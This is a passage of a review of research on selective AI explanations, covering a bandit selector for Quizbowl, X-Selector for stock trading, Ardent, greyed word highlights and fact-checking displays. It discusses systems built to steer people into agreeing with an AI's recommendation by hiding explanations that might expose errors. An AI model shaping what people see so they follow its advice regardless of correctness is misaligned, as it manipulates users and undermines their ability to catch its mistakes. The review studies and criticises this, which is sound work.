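The researchers would have to measure verifiability before the main experiment to avoid judging it after the fact. A separate group could look for errors in both versions, as Lim and colleagues' participants did, but the errors would be ones the model made by itself. If this group couldn't find more errors with the supposedly checkable version, the main experiment would not be a fair test of Fok and Weld's proposal.

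The accounts may also be right in combination. For example, the checkable version might help only people with a large bonus, which would mean that explanations help when people have both a way to verify the answer and a motive to do it. Detecting such a combination would take thousands of decisions. Starting with only the hard questions would take fewer, because the verification account predicts that only the checkable version will help there, while the difficulty account predicts that both versions will.

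The test would also need a current model. None of the language models identified in the experiments above is newer than GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Later models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, and the mistakes that remain may be harder to find in an explanation.

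## Whether a system can learn which explanations to show

Nobody can yet say in advance when an explanation will help a particular person. A selector could learn this by showing people different configurations, recording how well they decide, and favouring the configurations that work. The quiz selector learned this way while people played. The trading selector learned beforehand from other people's decisions, and it had a different aim, which was to bring each person's decision closer to the AI system's.

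### A quiz with twenty displays

Quizbowl is a trivia game that thousands of students play. Each question has four or five clues, ordered from most obscure to easiest, and players see or hear them one word at a time. Players press a buzzer to interrupt and answer. A right answer earns ten points, a wrong one loses five, and each player gets only one attempt. After every word, players must judge whether they know enough to risk an answer.

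Feng and Boyd-Graber gave each player an AI teammate that updated its best guess every four words. The guess was always on the screen, and the system could add any of the following to it:

- Alternatives: the AI's top five guesses, with a confidence score for each.
- Evidence: the four training examples most similar to the question.
- Question highlights: the words in the question that most influenced the guess.
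- Evidence highlights: the same words, marked wherever they appear in the evidence.
- Autopilot: a colour that turns the guess red when it is time to buzz and grey when it is better to wait. The rule recommends buzzing when the confidence scores of the two best guesses are more than 0.05 apart.

Alternatives and Autopilot switch on and off independently. The other three depend on each other, since the system can't highlight evidence that isn't on the screen. The researchers allowed five combinations of those three, which makes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 configurations in total. The selector picked one configuration before each question and kept it until the question ended, although the content of each explanation changed as new clues appeared.

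To help the selector choose, a user model predicted how the player would do on the question with each configuration. It used the 14 features described earlier and a numerical summary of the question's text from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Some of the features, such as the AI's current confidence, change every few words, and the researchers don't explain how the selector used them before the first clue.

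It is also unclear how much the system learned about each player. In an earlier draft, Feng and Boyd-Graber wrote that the user model's parameters stayed fixed during play, so new information about a player entered only through features such as that player's accuracy. They left this sentence out of the published version.

### The score

The score being forecast, called expected wins, gives each right answer a weight that depends on how much of the question the player has seen. The weights come from records of past games and reflect the chance of beating an opponent to the answer. A right answer halfway through a question is worth as much as six at the end. Counting right answers would ignore speed, and counting the words a player needed would treat all words alike, although answering one word sooner is much harder near the start of a question than near the end.

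As the researchers describe it, the score gives weight only to right answers. A player who answers wrongly then loses only the chance to score on that question, whereas the real game also deducts five points. The score also doesn't distinguish a player who follows bad guesses from one who rejects good ones, so a selector could raise it partly by making players bolder.

### Trying configurations and using the best so far

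At the start, it is unclear which configuration suits a player. If the selector always repeats the configuration with the best results so far, it may get stuck with one that did well early on by chance, but if it keeps experimenting, it keeps showing the player configurations that already look worse.

Researchers call this a contextual bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. In each round, the learner observes a context, picks one of several options (the "arms") and receives a reward. In the quiz, the context is the player and the question, the arms are the 20 configurations, and the reward is the expected-wins score. The usual measure of failure is regret, which *Bandits for Learning to Explain from Explanations* (2021) defines as the reward lost by choosing an arm instead of the best one. Regret is hard to avoid because the learner sees the reward only for the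 configuration it showed.

Feng and Boyd-Graber used a bandit algorithm called LinUCB, short for "linear upper confidence bound". In its standard form, it gives each configuration *c* the value

*θ*<sub>c</sub>·*x* + *α*√(*x*ᵀ*A*<sub>c</sub>⁻¹*x*)

and shows the configuration with the highest value. The features of the player and question make up *x*. The first term is the predicted reward, a weighted sum of those features with weights *θ*<sub>c</sub> learned from past rounds. The second is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix *A*<sub>c</sub> records which contexts the algorithm has already tried with that configuration, so the bonus is large when it has rarely tried the configuration in a similar context, and it shrinks with each trial. The constant *α* sets how much the algorithm favours exploration.

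As an invented example of one round, suppose the only feature is the question's subject, the next question is about history, and *α* is 0.2. A configuration's predicted reward is then its total reward on earlier history questions divided by one more than the number of those questions. Its bonus is *α* divided by the square root of the same divisor.

| Configuration | Past history questions | Total reward | Predicted reward | Bonus | Value |
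|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question highlights | 24 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Everything | 15 | 3.52 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Evidence | 3 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The selector shows the evidence, which has the lowest predicted reward but the largest bonus. If the player answers correctly halfway through the question, the reward is 0.3. The predicted reward for evidence rises to 1.02/5 = 0.204 and the bonus falls to 0.089. Their sum is 0.293, so the selector will show evidence again on the next history question. If the player answers wrongly, the reward is 0 and the sum drops to 0.144 + 0.089 = 0.233, so the selector will show everything on the next history question.

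The real problem is harder than this example because a session of 60 questions would allow only three trials of each of the 20 configurations. A selector therefore has to generalise from very few trials or start with what it has learned from other people.

### How the players scored

Twenty crowdworkers each answered 60 questions alone, and 20 experts played a tournament of 144 new questions against each other. In both experiments, players with selective explanations had the highest average total of any group of people with AI.

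Crowdworkers scored only slightly higher with selective explanations than with full ones. Those who saw only the AI's guess scored much worse than the AI alone, and those with selective explanations roughly matched it, so most of the improvement came from having explanations at all. Selection helped experts more clearly. With selective explanations, they scored higher than both the experts who saw every explanation and the AI alone.

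Feng and Boyd-Graber report no significance tests or margins of error for either experiment, which matters a great deal with so few players. Suppose five experts used each of the four displays in the tournament, and differences in skill alone gave players' average scores a standard deviation of 0.1 points per question (an invented figure). Two groups would then have to finish about 21 points apart to pass the usual significance test, on a chart whose scale ends at 70. A smaller lead could easily be due to which players happened to get which display.

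Part of the lead could also come from the tournament format. The first correct answer wins the question in Quizbowl, so a fast player may take points from opponents who have other displays, lowering the other groups' scores. Loan officers don't compete for the same application, so this effect wouldn't arise in their work.

The researchers also point out that selection's lead over full explanation grew during the game, as the selector gathered data and players got used to the AI. But they measured cumulative scores, and a constant advantage of 0.05 points per question would produce a lead of 0.5 points after ten questions and 3 points after 60 without any learning. The advantage per question would have to grow to show learning.

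### What the selector preferred

The explanations the selector chose to show the experts are better evidence of learning. At first it favoured the list of alternatives, perhaps because this was the easiest explanation to read. By about question 60 it had settled on question highlights first, then evidence, then alternatives.

This matched the order from an earlier experiment with the same game. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, randomly varied which of three explanations players saw on each question: the ranked guesses, the evidence and the highlights. They analysed 1,983 questions answered by 30 experts and 600 answered by 30 novices. They used a regression to separate the effect of each combination of explanations from the player's skill and the question's difficulty.

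Highlights were the most helpful single explanation for experts, and evidence was the most helpful for novices. Experts gained more from seeing both together than from either alone, but novices did not. Explanations also made novices bolder. They buzzed much later than experts without explanations but at about the same point with them, even though they were less accurate. The researchers concluded that novices trusted the system too much.

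The same kind of explanation could also help on one question and fail on another. One question described an essay by a man who refused to pay a poll tax in protest at the Mexican-American War. The evidence was a passage about Thoreau's refusal to pay, and three experts who saw it gave the right answer, *Civil Disobedience*, before they were halfway through the question. No expert without the evidence answered correctly until 72% of the way through. On a question about Copernicus, the AI's guess was right, but the evidence included a statement that the preface to his book "was not actually by him". Three experts who saw this passage rejected the guess and answered wrongly.

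The matching order suggests that the selector found a real difference between the explanations. However, this is an order of averages, and a designer could use it to choose one fixed configuration for all experts. A selector that learned to show highlights to experts and evidence to novices would be more impressive. Feng and Boyd-Graber say that a single selector trained on both groups should in theory learn this. They couldn't test it because Quizbowl is too hard for crowdworkers without help, and even harder when they compete with experts.

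### Predicting what a trader will do

Fukuchi and Yamada's trading selector, X-Selector, bases its choices on a model of users that they trained in advance, so it doesn't experiment on the person using it. Participants started with a virtual three million yen. Each day they looked at a price chart and entered a first order to buy, sell or hold. They then saw the AI's forecast of the probability that the share price would rise by more than 2%, fall by more than 2%, or stay in between, and entered a final order.

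Nine explanations could accompany the forecast. Each of the three outcomes had a heat map showing which parts of the chart pointed to it, and two sentences arguing for it. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote the sentences. Each explanation could be shown or left out, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

X-Selector has two parts. One is a trading program that turns the forecast into a recommended order. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning to make as much money as possible. Participants never saw its recommendation. The other part is a user model, which predicts the person's final order under each of the 512 combinations. Its inputs are the date, the forecast, the person's gains or losses so far, their first order and the explanations. X-Selector then shows the combination that minimises

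|E[*d*<sub>user</sub>] − E[*d*<sub>AI</sub>]|,

the distance between the order it expects from the person and the order it recommends.

The user model was difficult to train, and an initial version always predicted almost no change from the first order. A revised version predicted separately whether people would change their order and by how much. It multiplied the probability of a change by the predicted size and added the result to the first order to get the expected final order.

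Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a participant's first order is to buy 200 shares and the hidden recommendation is to buy 500. If X-Selector shows only the heat map for a price rise, the user model estimates a 50% chance that the person will buy 400 more, so the expected order is 200 + 0.5 × 400 = 400. If it shows all nine explanations, the model estimates a 40% chance that the person will buy 50 more, so the expected order is 220. X-Selector picks the heat map because 400 is closer to 500. It would make the same choice if the price were about to fall, because the formula doesn't include the true future price.

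On data it hadn't trained on, the user model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.429 with people's decisions. Squared, that means they account for roughly 18% of the variation in those decisions. Some of that probably comes from the date and the first order. The researchers don't report how well the model predicts decisions without the explanations, so the correlation doesn't show how well it predicts the explanations' effects, which X-Selector needs it to predict.

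### Profits with a good and a bad forecast

The next table combines the preliminary experiment, which compared the fixed policies, with the later test of X-Selector.

| Policy | Forecast right 75% of the time | Forecast right 33.3% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Clearly the weakest | No worse than advice only |
| Advice only | Slightly better than full explanation | No better than no AI |
| Full explanation | Worse than explaining only the likeliest outcome | Best |
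| Only the likeliest outcome explained | Better than full explanation | Better than advice only, worse than full explanation |
| X-Selector | Better than both other explanation policies | About the same as explaining only the likeliest outcome |

X-Selector did best when the forecast was accurate, and full explanation did better when the forecast was at chance level. The researchers suggest that full explanation pushed people less strongly towards the AI's forecast, which was a drawback when the forecast was good, but that it gave them several points of view when the forecast was bad.

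The evidence for this pattern is thin. Only 39 people finished the test of X-Selector with the accurate forecast and 35 with the poor one. Fukuchi and Yamada seem to have compared them with the groups from the preliminary experiment, and they report no significance test.

X-Selector's lead may also depend on a few days in one price history. The price rose until day 14, and under the policy of explaining only the most likely outcome, people saw reasons to expect a rise for 12 days in a row, which helped them. The price then fell steeply around day 16. X-Selector showed explanations for both a fall and a stable price, which the researchers think may have persuaded people to sell more.

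*User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024), a later version of the paper, adds a measure of whether the steering worked, the correlation between each participant's orders and the hidden recommendations. With the accurate forecast, these correlations clustered around zero under the other two explanation policies and were higher with X-Selector. With the poor forecast, X-Selector did not raise them.

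This changes the likely reason for X-Selector's weaker result. In the first version, the researchers wrote that poor forecasts had led to poor recommendations, which misled people. But if people followed the recommendations no more closely than they did with other displays, the steering can't have misled them much. In the later version, the researchers suggest that people may have noticed that the AI was unreliable and decided for themselves. That doesn't explain why they made less money than people who saw everything. X-Selector may have removed reasons to doubt the forecast by hiding explanations for the less likely outcomes.

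The later version also reports that, when the forecast was poor, there was almost no correlation (*r* = 0.048) between how closely X-Selector's users followed the recommendations and how much money they ended with. With 35 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.29 to 0.38, so following the recommendations could still have been moderately helpful or harmful.

### Winning or agreeing

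The quiz selector is designed to raise the score of the person and the AI together, while X-Selector is designed to make the person agree with the AI. In a decision with two options, these goals coincide when the AI's advice is right, because the person must follow it to be correct. When the advice is wrong, the person is correct only if they reject it, so the configuration that produces the most agreement is the worst one to show.

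Over many cases, the result depends on the AI's accuracy. As an invented example, suppose a designer has a persuasive display and a cautious one. With the persuasive display, people follow 95% of the AI's correct advice and 80% of its wrong advice. With the cautious display, they follow 85% of the correct advice and 45% of the wrong advice.

| AI accuracy | Advice followed, persuasive | Advice followed, cautious | Correct decisions, persuasive | Correct decisions, cautious |
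|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 82.0% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 75.0% | 76.3% | 77.5% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 65.0% | 57.5% | 70.0% |

A selector that maximises agreement picks the persuasive display in every row, but one that maximises correct decisions picks it only when the AI is right more than about 78% of the time. When the AI is right 50% of the time, the choice of objective makes a difference of 12.5 points. The trading results are similar, except that with the poor forecast the steering seems to have failed rather than worked and done harm.

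Maximising correct decisions has a weakness too. In the first row, it also favours the display where people follow 80% of wrong advice, because wrong advice is rare. If approving a bad loan costs a bank far more than refusing a good one, the selector's score has to include those costs.

Fukuchi and Yamada propose matching the strength of the guidance to the AI's accuracy. That would help if a model were known to be inaccurate overall, but if the model were mostly accurate, the guidance would still push people towards its occasional mistakes. To avoid this, the selector would need some sign that the advice in a particular case was wrong.

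*Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations* (Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) describes Ardent, another system with the agreement objective. A person states an intended action, the AI proposes its own, and Ardent shows explanations one at a time for as long as the person wants more. Like LinUCB, Ardent learns by trial, but it explores through Thompson sampling, which means it randomly draws one plausible estimate of how convincing each explanation is, then acts as if that estimate were true. Chan and colleagues report that Ardent did better than competing systems in simulations and in a study where people classified images.

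Chan and colleagues recognise the danger. They criticise commercial recommenders for assuming that the system is always better than the person, and they want explanations to make nonsensical advice easy to spot. Ideally, they write, a system would determine whether the person or the AI was right and encourage the person to ignore bad advice. But Ardent's objective is to maximise the number of times people take the AI's proposed action. An explanation that exposes an error would lower that number, and because Ardent shows the most convincing explanations first, people would see that explanation last or not at all.

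The system can observe agreement immediately, which is a practical advantage. In a quiz, the right answer is also available within seconds, but loan outcomes come too late for a bandit to learn from them while officers work. To train a selector for correct decisions, a bank would probably have to use practice sessions with old applications whose outcomes it knows.

A selector could also aim to improve the person's own skill. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* tested explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the answer a person was predicted to give, in a task about recommending exercise. These explanations improved people's skill more than one-sided ones did, without lowering the accuracy of their decisions. Feng and Boyd-Graber also mention long-term learning as an alternative to their expected-wins score.

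### Tests with newer language models

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the quiz or trading experiment with a current language model. Some recent work uses similar methods for other purposes. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026) describes a bandit that learns, for each user, how an agent should use memory and tools, ask for confirmation and present its answers, but it does not test whether explanations improve people's decisions. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), a language model adapts the tone, detail and format of its explanations to the reader. The study measured satisfaction and perceived fit, and its results are exploratory.

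The closest work is *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, by Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026). They criticise X-Selector for steering people towards a chosen response instead of clarifying what is true. Their system also uses a model of human decisions, but rewards explanations for leading people to the correct answer. It writes new explanations instead of choosing from a fixed set.

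Participants judged whether a short Reddit post was by a person or an AI. The explanations listed things to look for, such as "neatly balanced emotional contrasts", but never gave a verdict. The researchers first collected 21,263 judgements from 2,452 volunteers, using explanations by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1. People were right only 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.

The researchers trained a simulator on these judgements to predict whether someone who saw a given post and explanation would call the post AI-written. It predicted 71.0% of individual judgements correctly. The maximum on these data is 72.9% for a predictor without information about the person answering. Without the explanations, the simulator's accuracy fell to 60.8%, so it had learned something about their effects. X-Selector's user model lacks such a check.

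The last step was to train Qwen 3.6, an openly available language model, to write better explanations. It wrote eight for each post, and each earned the reward

*r* = max(1 + ln *q*, −5),

where *q* is the simulator's predicted probability that a person would judge the post correctly. The logarithm makes misleading explanations costly. Raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about 0.6 to the reward, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.05 takes away 2.3. The training also penalised long explanations.

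In the final experiment, 693 new participants saw explanations from one of four versions of the model. The figures are estimates that adjust for differences between people and between posts.

| What the training rewarded | People's accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by simulated people, based on real human judgements | 63.7% | 60.4% to 66.8% |
| Correct decisions by simulated people, based on a language model's judgements | 55.1% | 50.9% to 59.2% |
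| The model's own correct verdicts | 54.6% | Not given |
| Explanations that a language model preferred | 51.0% | 47.5% to 54.5% |

The first version was significantly better than each of the others, which is stronger statistical evidence than there is for either selector. The first two rows suggest that real human judgements are hard to replace with simulated ones. The language model that simulated the participants judged 76.4% of posts correctly, so it was a poor guide to what would help people whose accuracy was close to chance.

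But nobody in the final experiment judged the posts without an explanation, and nobody saw the AI's verdict, so we can't tell whether even the best explanations worked better than showing the verdict alone. This matters because an explanation's wording can give the verdict away. For example, "neatly balanced" suggests a machine, and "informal emotive language" suggests a person. In the first round of data, people recognised 65.3% of AI-written posts when the explanation pointed to machine-like features, but only 37.3% when it pointed to human ones. The training may therefore have taught Qwen to hint at its answer more clearly. The version rewarded for its own verdicts classified 85.7% of test posts correctly, so people who copied those verdicts would probably have done far better than the 63.7% achieved with the best explanations.

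## Whether part of an explanation works better than the whole

The quiz and trading selectors showed or hid whole explanations. A designer can also show only part of an explanation, for example by giving a loan officer three bars of the chart instead of eleven. Cutting parts could remove distracting reasons, leave some of the work to the reader, or hide the AI's conclusion while keeping its evidence.

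### Words that readers would ignore

Lai and colleagues tried to remove distractions. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with predictions from a version of BERT. The researchers had trained it on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes. A method called LIME approximated the model's behaviour on each review with a weighted sum of words. The screen highlighted the ten words with the largest weights, in blue if they had pushed the model towards "positive" and in red if towards "negative".

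Some of the highlighted words, such as "this" and "to", give a human reader no information about the film. The researchers therefore first asked people which words mattered to them in ten reviews. One group wrote down the words that seemed important, while another saw the model's highlights and agreed or disagreed with each one.

The researchers trained a small statistical model on about 100 examples from each person to predict whether that person would consider any other word relevant. The model represented each word as 100 numbers that reflect how people use it, so marking "excellent" as relevant also made similar words more likely to be predicted relevant. In the main task, highlighted words that the model predicted to be irrelevant turned grey but stayed on the screen.

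The first study had 118 participants, including a control group that saw every highlight in colour. Neither accuracy (*p* = 0.09) nor over-reliance (*p* = 0.06) differed significantly between the three groups, and the people who had written down their own words did slightly worse than the others on both. Both selective groups found the work more mentally demanding than the control group did, probably because of the marking, but they also rated the AI as more useful.

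The quality of the marks may explain the poor result. People who wrote down words listed only 11 different ones on average, mostly praise such as "masterpiece" and "amazing". Those who responded to the highlights approved 52. The small model had so little to learn from that it often greyed out useful words such as "best" and "like". In one enthusiastic review that the AI had classified as negative, the small model left "this" and "to" in red.

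Responding to highlights also had a flaw. The words that the resulting models greyed out most often included "not", "no" and "bad". The small model processes each word without its neighbours, so it can't account for "not" reversing the meaning of "good" in "not good".

### A panel instead of the reader

In the second study, 161 new people did the main task without marking any words. The researchers combined the responses of the first study's highlight group by majority vote and trained one small model for everyone. Half the participants judged the same 20 reviews as in the first study, and half judged random draws. The table shows the results for the random draws.

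| | All highlights in colour | Irrelevant highlights in grey |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Advice followed, right or wrong | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Wrong advice followed (over-reliance) | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Right advice followed (calculated) | 93.6% | 95.1% |

Half the advice was right, so the second row is the average of the two rows below it. The last row is therefore 2 × 69.0 − 44.4 = 93.6 for people who saw every highlight in colour and 2 × 63.3 − 31.5 = 95.1 for people with greyed highlights. The gap between the shares of right and wrong advice followed was 49.2 points in the first group and 63.6 in the second, so people with greyed highlights didn't just become more sceptical.

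On the fixed set of 20 reviews, selection brought no gain, and accuracy was if anything slightly lower. The result on the random draws was statistically significant, but nobody seems to have repeated it.

The differences in mental demand and usefulness disappeared in this study, which suggests that the marking had caused them. But people shown selected highlights still felt they understood the AI better.

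### The gain with a more accurate model

Over-reliance greatly lowers people's accuracy when the model is wrong half the time. The accuracy formula, *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*), gives how often they would be right with better models if they kept following right and wrong advice at the same rates.

| AI accuracy | All highlights in colour | Irrelevant highlights in grey | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
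| 50% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 7.2 points |
| 80% | 86.0% | 89.8% | 3.8 |
| 95% | 91.7% | 93.8% | 2.1 |

The gain shrinks because most of it comes from the 12.9-point fall in over-reliance, which matters only when the AI is wrong. The last row uses roughly the accuracy that Lai and colleagues give for the best models of the time. Greying out words still helps at that accuracy, but someone who copied every prediction would do better than either group. With greyed highlights, the person and the AI together beat the AI alone only if the AI's accuracy is below about 93%.

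### Why greying out might help

Lai and colleagues think greying out removes more of the words that support a wrong answer. When the AI was wrong, 35.9% of the highlighted words in the full display supported the correct answer, compared with 43.5% of the words still in colour after greying out. When the AI was right, the share barely changed, from 77.7% to 79.2%. If these percentages reflect total word counts, words supporting the correct answer were about 1.4 times as likely to keep their colour as words supporting the AI's wrong answer.

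This makes sense for a model trained on 200 reviews, which will have picked up accidental associations. For example, it may link "this" with negative reviews because a few of them happened to use the word more often. Its errors will often depend on such associations, but a human reader would dismiss words like "this" as evidence.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Even after selection, most of the coloured words still supported the AI's wrong answer, so people can't simply have gone with the more common colour. The highlights also shifted in the same direction on the fixed set of reviews, where accuracy didn't improve. The shift alone therefore can't be enough to improve accuracy, though it may be necessary.

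The greyed display also contained more information than the "full" one. It showed every word that had influenced the model, plus a prediction of which of those words other readers would dismiss. Lai and colleagues connect this to Chen and colleagues' theory that people can use highlights to find a model's errors only by comparing them with their own ideas about what should matter. Greying words does part of that comparison for them. On this view, the benefit came from the panel's second opinion, and could have been lost if the words had been deleted instead of greyed.

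The loan model treats a missing credit record as a bad one. Deleting the bar for the missing record because a panel of officers considered it irrelevant would hide this error. Greying it out would show a loan officer that the longest bar on the chart is one that experienced colleagues consider irrelevant, which is a good reason to doubt the recommendation.

### Leaving the reader some of the work

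Removing part of an explanation could also make people think before accepting advice. Psychologists call designs meant to do this cognitive forcing, and Buçinca and colleagues have tested displays of this kind. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that such designs have reduced reliance on correct advice as well as incorrect advice.

Cutting an explanation to make people think carries a further risk, because the shorter version may expose fewer of the AI's errors. Suppose the full explanation exposes all of them and people catch a share *d*. The partial version exposes a share *s*, and people catch a share *d*′ of those. Leaving aside errors that people would find without any explanation, the partial version is better only if

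*s* × *d*′ > *d*.

If people catch 60% of errors with the full explanation, a partial explanation that exposes only half of the errors can't do as well, even if people catch every error it exposes. One that exposes 80% does better if people catch more than 75% of those. A partial explanation therefore works better only if the extra thought it prompts helps people catch more errors than they miss because of the omitted information.

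### Evidence without the conclusion

Miller describes another weakness of cognitive forcing in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Some designs show the explanation but withhold the AI's recommendation at first. The explanation still covers only the option the AI chose, so it gives the person little help in weighing the alternatives.

Search results and quotations can support any answer, including one the AI rejected. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, compared them with other parts of an AI assistant's output. Participants judged whether sentences from a chatbot's answers were factually accurate. The researchers built the assistant from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. If a sentence called strawberries a good source of vitamin C,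 for example, the assistant could quote a daily requirement of 40 mg and a content of 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries, which a reader can compare without knowing the verdict.

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between its verdicts as a confidence score. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower, where its verdict was right 60.5% of the time. Each of the ten groups had about 72 people. Everyone who saw quotations or reasoning also saw the search results.

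| What people saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning | 69–71% | Higher | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning, confidence | 69–71% | Higher | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
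| Quotations, reasoning, verdict, confidence | About 69% | 84% | About 46% |
| Verdict | 69–71% | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict, confidence | About 68% | Higher | Lower |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The ranges and the figures marked "about" are estimates from the study's other results.

The quotations were the only display that clearly helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy further when the AI was right, but lowered it to about 45% when the AI was wrong, far below the accuracy of people with no help. Quotations alone widened the gap between how often people agreed with right verdicts and how often they agreed with wrong ones, from about 33 points to 43. The fuller display, which mostly made people agree with the AI, left the gap at about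 31.

The experiment doesn't establish that quotations work better than the full output. Quotations were significantly better than only two of the other displays, the verdict with confidence and the two opposing outputs. Their advantage over no assistance was also statistically significant (*p* = 0.023), but that was one of nine such comparisons, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely they are to get a result like this by chance.

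The ranking also depends on how often the AI is right. With the rates in the table, quotations alone lead to more correct judgements than quotations with reasoning and a verdict only when the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. If it were right 80% of the time, people would judge correctly 77.8% of the time with the fuller display and 76.2% with quotations alone, but the AI alone would be more accurate than either. When the fuller display has a clear advantage, having a person make the judgement no longer improves on the AI's accuracy.

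Showing less didn't save time either. People were slower with every display than without help, and slowest with the search results alone. They had to read the results and draw their own conclusions, which may be why the quotations were less misleading.

In a further test, offering a bonus equal to an hour's pay for judging at least 80% of sentences correctly did not solve the problem either. People who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict still did much worse than people without assistance on the sentences the AI got wrong. In the maze studies, however, a higher reward had reduced over-reliance. Checking a claim against several websites takes more skill than tracing a path through a maze, so the fact-checkers may have been willing to check but unable to.

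### Fact-checkers with more practice

The researchers later repeated four of the conditions with people from the same pool, who by then had more fact-checking experience. Their accuracy on the same 280 sentences was now 74.1% without assistance. Quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly, and the full output with the confidence score lowered it to 70.0% (*p* = 0.004).

The researchers conclude that assistance has to change as people improve. That is plausible, since someone who has learned to find good sources gains less from the AI's selection. But the early benefit from quotations could also have been partly luck. The later round was the larger test, with about 471 people in each condition, although the same person could take part in more than one. The harm from the full output is better supported than the benefit from quotations, at least for experienced people.

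De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested cognitive forcing and similar strategies in single sessions. A loan officer may use the same display for years, so results from one session could be a poor guide to its value.

### What people prefer to read

People don't consistently prefer short explanations in surveys. Ahn and colleagues analysed 2022 survey answers from 698 people. Each person read about one AI decision, such as a loan refusal, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and ranked six styles of explanation. Complete explanations, which gave all the causes, ranked first overall for sufficiency, understandability, usefulness, trust and general preference. People also said it was harder to pick out the important information in them, so they seem to have accepted some extra effort for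 a fuller account.

For the loan refusal, people instead liked two other explanations best: a counterfactual, which told the applicant what would have led to approval, and a comparison with someone who had received a loan. Both are short and suggest what to change. That is useful for an applicant, but the loan officer needs to know whether the refusal is right.

Length alone doesn't explain the rankings. The only other thorough style compared the person in detail with similar people who received the same decision, and it ranked second to last for trust and usefulness. The least popular style was a shorter version of the same comparison.

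People's comments suggest a problem with letting readers choose which reasons to keep. Many preferred explanations that mentioned the factors they already considered important. In the loan scenario, 17 comments mentioned income and 17 mentioned employment, and one person insisted that only being unemployed mattered. A chart trimmed to suit such readers would confirm what they already believe. If the model had made a mistake about another factor, the trimmed chart could hide it and still get good ratings.

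People prefer a shorter version even more strongly when the explanation is a reasoning trace. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked people to rate traces that DeepSeek R1 produced for questions about which events happened at the same time. Separate groups of 25 saw either the raw traces or summaries of under 100 words written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

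| Median rating, from 1 to 5 | Raw trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| "I understood the reasoning" | 3.46 | 4.55 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 |

Bhambri and colleagues compared the raw traces with short traces that a program had put together from the relevant facts, and tested the differences for statistical significance. They report no such test between the raw traces and the summaries, but the differences in the table are large.

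Participants in this study didn't have to judge whether an answer was right, and the researchers summarised only traces that led to correct answers. The ratings therefore don't measure whether a summary helps people catch mistakes. In the false-trust study, people were slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the full trace than with a summary, although the difference could easily be due to chance. A summary of a wrong trace might state the faulty step more clearly, or it might leave that step out and make the answer look sound. Designers need to know how often each happens, and they can't learn that from ratings of clarity.

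### Choosing what to cut

Across these experiments, the amount of text shown predicts little about how well people perform. Search results alone didn't help fact-checkers, adding quotations helped at first, and adding the reasoning and verdict made them worse at catching the AI's errors. What the designer removes seems to matter more. Lai and colleagues greyed out mostly words that readers couldn't use. When fact-checkers weren't shown the verdict, they had no conclusion to accept or reject, but they could still check the quotations.

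This pattern supports the idea that explanations help when people can verify the answer, but it comes from sorting the results afterwards. Researchers could test the idea properly by cutting the same explanation in two ways. One version would leave out only parts that judges had already rated as useless for checking the answer, and the other would leave out the same amount of useful material. Both versions should improve people's judgement if shortness itself helps, but only the first should if the benefit depends on being able to check the answer.

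Who chooses the parts also matters. The reader knows what seems relevant but has little time to explain it: the first film-review study collected only 11 words per person. A panel can supply more examples without any effort from the reader, but its judgement is useful only if its members understand the task. Almost anyone can judge a film review, but for harder decisions Lai and colleagues suggest consulting experts. Experts can share bad habits too, such as ignoring recent changes in an applicant's debts.

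When the fact-checking assistant's verdict was wrong, people who saw its quotations did no worse than unaided people. The assistant chose the quotations itself, and a model that misunderstands a claim may also search for the wrong evidence. But the quotations came word for word from web pages that people could open, so a poor selection didn't prevent them from looking further. If a loan model shows an officer only three bars from its own chart, the officer can't see the rest unless the chart can be expanded.

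A bank could test a shorter display on old applications before any officer uses it. It would take the cases in which the model's advice was wrong and the full display contained a fact that revealed the error, then count how often the shorter display still included that fact. If it did in 60% of those cases, and officers using the full display caught 65% of the errors, officers using the shorter display could match that rate only by catching some errors without seeing the fact that revealed them.

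## Whether to explain only in some cases

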